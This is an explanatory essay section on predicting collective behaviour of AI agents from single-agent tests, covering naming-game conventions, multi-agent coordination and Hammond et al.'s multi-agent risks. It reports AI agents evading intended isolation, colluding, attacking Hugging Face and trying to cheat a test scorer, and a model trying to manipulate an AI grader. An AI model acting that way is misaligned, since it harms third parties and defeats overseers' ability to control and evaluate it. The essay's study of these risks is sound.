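Researchers have since explained other small networks in similar detail. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach from addition to the operations of other mathematical groups. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers trained on clock addition may use either the "Clock" method described above or another called "Pizza". So someone who correctly predicts that a network will learn to add may still not know which method it will use. Quirke and Barez found that transformers trained on ordinary addition of long numbers split the work by digit position and use different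 methods for different positions. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) studies a harder operation, raising numbers to powers on a clock.

These tasks are tiny compared with what a large language model does. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for a one-layer network trained on one task, and their progress measures apply only to that task. For large models, Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who wrote that a model's mechanisms "can apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Even if a description that large were accurate, using it to predict what the model will do might be no easier than running the model.

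A future model's parameters don't exist until someone trains it. Predicting the model from its components therefore also requires deriving those parameters from the training data, the network's design and the rule that adjusts the parameters. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, explaining how training produces a network's mechanisms is an open problem, even for networks that only do clock addition.

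## Can the behaviour of many AI agents be predicted from one?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, and respond to the results. A group of agents resembles traffic more closely than a single model does, because agents, like cars and their drivers, are separate and can be studied one at a time. A single parameter in a model does so little by itself that it is hard to learn much from it, but researchers can take one agent out of a group, put it in any situation and record its response thousands of times. They can even return it to exactly the same state before each trial, which nobody can do with a driver. They can then test whether these responses explain something that only a group can do, such as agreeing on a word.

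### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a game. Each step paired two agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Each agent picked a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50.

Each agent's prompt described its last five games, including both players' letters and the points. It didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population or that its partners changed. The researchers shuffled the list every time so that a letter's position couldn't favour it. Each population consisted of copies of one model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. (All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.)

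Matches were rare at first, because two random choices from ten letters agree one time in ten. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent was using it. Three of the models reached agreement by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed after a similar number of rounds. The agents had no incentive to reach general agreement, because they scored points only for matching one partner at a time.

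### A bias that single agents didn't show

If the agents have no favourite letter, we might expect each letter to win equally often. To check, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. They then compared the first choices of single agents, which had no past games to remember, with the letter that whole populations settled on.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Populations settling on M, out of 40 |
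|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the differences in first choices was statistically significant. Llama 3 agents, if anything, leaned very slightly towards Q, yet every population of them settled on M. The result for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

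The cause was how agents responded to their memories. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. Averaged over the four possible first games, it chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, so it still had no clear preference. The preference appeared after two games. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next in 85 per cent of trials. After failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q next in only 45 per cent. If the letters were interchangeable, these figures would be the same. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of choosing M was now 56 per cent. Agents therefore encountered M more often, matched on it more often and kept choosing it.

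Ashery and colleagues write that the collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents", which is true of agents with no memories. But they found the cause by giving single agents different memories and recording the agents' choices. With two letters and five remembered games, there are 1,024 possible full memories, and for two of the Llama models the researchers measured how likely an agent was to choose M after each one. The bias is weakly emergent, because anyone with these figures, and those for shorter memories, could simulate a population without using the language model again.

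The simulation is still needed because some memories occur much more often than others. For Llama 3.1, a forecaster who averaged the agents' responses in the second round would have predicted Q, the wrong letter.

The bias also varied with the names on offer. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance. The bias doesn't seem to come from the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training developed a bias too.

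### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Once a population had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one. If there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
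| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any outside pressure. Among Llama 2 agents, the group needed to overturn M was a majority, two-thirds of the population. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran that experiment only three times.

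Mathematicians and physicists had studied naming games long before language models could play them. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of words. One agent says a random word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. This model correctly predicted that a population would agree without a leader, and its curve for the rise in matches was close to the language models' curves. It also predicted that committed minorities could overturn a convention.

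The older model was wrong about which word would win. It gives every word an equal chance unless agents prefer one from the beginning, in which case even a small preference decides the outcome. It doesn't allow for a preference that appears only after two games. Theoretical estimates of the minority needed ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and an experiment with people suggested 25 per cent, but several of the figures in the table fall well outside that range. Both errors probably arose because the older model treats words as interchangeable and the language models didn't, so a forecaster who used it had the wrong interaction rule.

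### When agents have to do different things

The agents in the naming game succeed by all doing the same thing, but in some other tasks this would make a group fail. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had each agent in a group propose a whole number, and the group succeeded if the proposals added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what the others had proposed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

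One agent could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. Ten agents that all respond in the same way will overshoot together, first in one direction and then in the other. If they all propose 50, the total is 500, and if they all go up to 51, it is 510, so they can never reach a target of 503. To reach it, some agents have to respond differently from the rest.

In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra member reduced a group's odds of success by about 8 per cent. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are 37 per cent of those for a group of three.

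Riedl then ran 600 games with ten agents each. In a third of the games, the agents received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received an invented personality and background. In the remaining third, the agents received these personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

To look for coordination, he used the idea of information that no single part carries, as with the parity of the three switches. The whole here was the group's error, meaning the total minus the target, and one of his measures was

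score = information that the error gives about the next error − the sum of what each agent's proposal gives about it

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its future error better than the agents' proposals do when taken one at a time. The score can miss coordination because it adds up the information from each agent, so it counts information that several agents share several times.

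Typical scores were well above zero in all three conditions, including the one with only the rules. This evidence depends on pooling the games, because only about 3.5 per cent of them individually passed the usual 5 per cent test of significance, fewer than we would expect by chance. A different measure, how much information any three agents' proposals together gave about the next error, was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Agents with personas also differed from each other more consistently, especially when they had the extra instruction.

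The success rates of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly across the three conditions, so the prompts had a clearer effect on how the groups worked than on how often they succeeded. Across the games, the more successful groups tended to combine shared information with information that only several agents together carried, though neither predicted success by itself. Riedl notes that he studied only one task and didn't try to show that groups outperform single agents.

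*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for groups that outperform single agents, because people often explain such results by saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. Testing is more careful than inferring emergence from a good score. But the tests require a recording of the group, so we can't use them to predict what a group will do. The finding that one added instruction changed how the agents coordinated is more useful for prediction. An agent's prompt is part of its interaction rule, so results from tests with one prompt may not apply to groups that use another.

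### Why tests of single agents can miss failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that swerve in the same direction to avoid a crash. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for example by using up something they share. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example to keep prices high.

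They also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have different information, or find it hard to trust one another's promises. Competition may favour undesirable behaviour. Small changes in how agents are connected can have large effects, and agents that adapt to each other can create feedback loops. A group may develop abilities or goals that its members lack, and the connections between members give attackers new opportunities.

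In early 2025, when developers mostly tested AI systems in isolation, Hammond and colleagues explained why this can give false reassurance. One reason is that systems can combine their abilities. They report an experiment that paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer safeguards. When researchers asked for deliberately insecure code, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

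An agent may also treat other AI systems differently from people. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama model on documents describing how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a person.

Agents may also fail on the same cases. Suppose ten agents check a document and each misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the agents are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, the chance is still 10 per cent. Testing one copy measures the 10 per cent rate but doesn't show that adding nine more won't help.

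A better test of one agent could have caught some of these problems. For the film reviewer, for example, the test only had to include telling it that its scorer was a machine. Hammond and colleagues write that emergent properties are hard to predict from individual components "by definition", but the naming game suggests that this is too strong. Their claim that little is known about when groups of agents will develop dangerous goals or abilities is better supported. At the time, they knew of no case in which advanced agents had acted as a collective, but a strong candidate appeared in July 2026.

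### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI, their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

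METR concluded that the group did several things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have done alone. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that would give the others useful information. A test of one isolated agent could hardly reveal this behaviour, because no other agent would be there to benefit.

The agents also developed conventions, as the populations in the naming game did. One of them set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another had the same idea, apparently independently, and the practice spread.

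On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent of the agents on the message board to over 90 per cent. The rise alone doesn't show whether this was a tipping point, though it looks like one. Stopping a few early participants might have prevented the rest from following if agents joined because others had, but it would have made much less difference if each joined because the breakthrough made the attack look useful. METR found signs of both motives. The agents tended to help their "peers" and also expected the results to be useful.

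### Could tests of single agents have predicted the attack?

Tests of single agents could probably have predicted parts of the attack. Giving one agent an impossible task might have shown that it would look for ways to cheat. Researchers could also have shown an agent messages from others planning an attack and recorded how often it joined in, much as Ashery and colleagues gave agents different memories. But somebody would have had to think of this test, and the possible conversations among hundreds of agents, unlike the 1,024 memories, are far too varied to list. A test under the conditions OpenAI intended, with no contact between agents, would have left out the communication that the attack depended on.

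The behaviour of earlier groups was a more direct warning. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Someone who knew this could have predicted that agents would find ways to communicate again, but not that hundreds of them would attack Hugging Face. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

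The investigation wasn't meant to establish whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher said that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, but the investigators didn't examine whether this explained what happened.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 also can't be used as the chance that a typical agent would join such an attack, because the 1,200 were the agents that had found the message board, usually while looking for a way round an impossible task. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found it. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Without further experiments, it is hard to say how much the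 coordination helped the group and how much it distracted them.

### What would a forecast need?

To predict how a group of AI agents will behave, researchers need to know how the agents respond to one another, which scores on solo tasks don't show. When agents exchange free text, researchers can't test every possible conversation history. They could sort histories into categories, for example by how many other agents have already joined in, and check whether agents respond similarly to all the histories in a category.

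Knowing how agents respond on average may not be enough to predict what a group of them will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical on average, so a forecaster would need to know how the individuals vary. Agents that are copies of one model can also vary, because they have different prompts, tasks and memories.

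The forecaster also needs to know who can communicate with whom. Suppose every agent that believes a false claim passes it on to ten others at random, each of which has an 8 per cent chance of believing it. Each believer produces 0.8 new believers on average, and the claim dies out after convincing about five agents. If the chance is 12 per cent, each believer produces 1.2 on average, and the claim can spread to about a third of a large population. A test with 100 trials could easily fail to distinguish 8 per cent from 12. The average also rises to 1.2 if the chance stays at 8 per cent but each believer contacts 15 others instead of ten, even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

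The real connections between agents may differ from the intended ones. In OpenAI's plan for the hacking test, no agent could contact another, so a forecast based on the plan would have left out the message board. Predicting what the agents would do together therefore meant, in part, predicting whether they could find a way to communicate, which depended on the computer system as well as the agents.

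Group size matters too. Agreement in the naming game took about as many rounds with 200 agents as with 24, but Riedl's groups did worse as they grew. Neither study tested anywhere near 1,200 agents. Researchers could test groups of 10, 30, 100 and 300, use the results to predict what 1,000 agents would do, and then run a group of 1,000 to check the prediction. Hammond and colleagues warn that experiments with many advanced agents are very expensive. A cheaper simulation based on agents' measured responses could help, but researchers would have to check it against some real groups, and some questions may still require running the whole system.

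To find thresholds, researchers need to change one thing gradually, such as the number of committed agents or the number of contacts each agent has. Riedl's estimate of 8 per cent per extra member wouldn't reveal a threshold, because his statistical model assumes that every extra member has the same effect on the odds. Researchers would also need many runs near a threshold, because identical groups may behave differently there, as traffic did in Nagoya.

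Predicting how agents will behave together is easier for a company that tests only its own. Once deployed, those agents will also meet other companies' agents, whose prompts and responses the company may not know. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may have to test their agents together. They worry that commercial secrecy will discourage this, and think governments could help arrange it.
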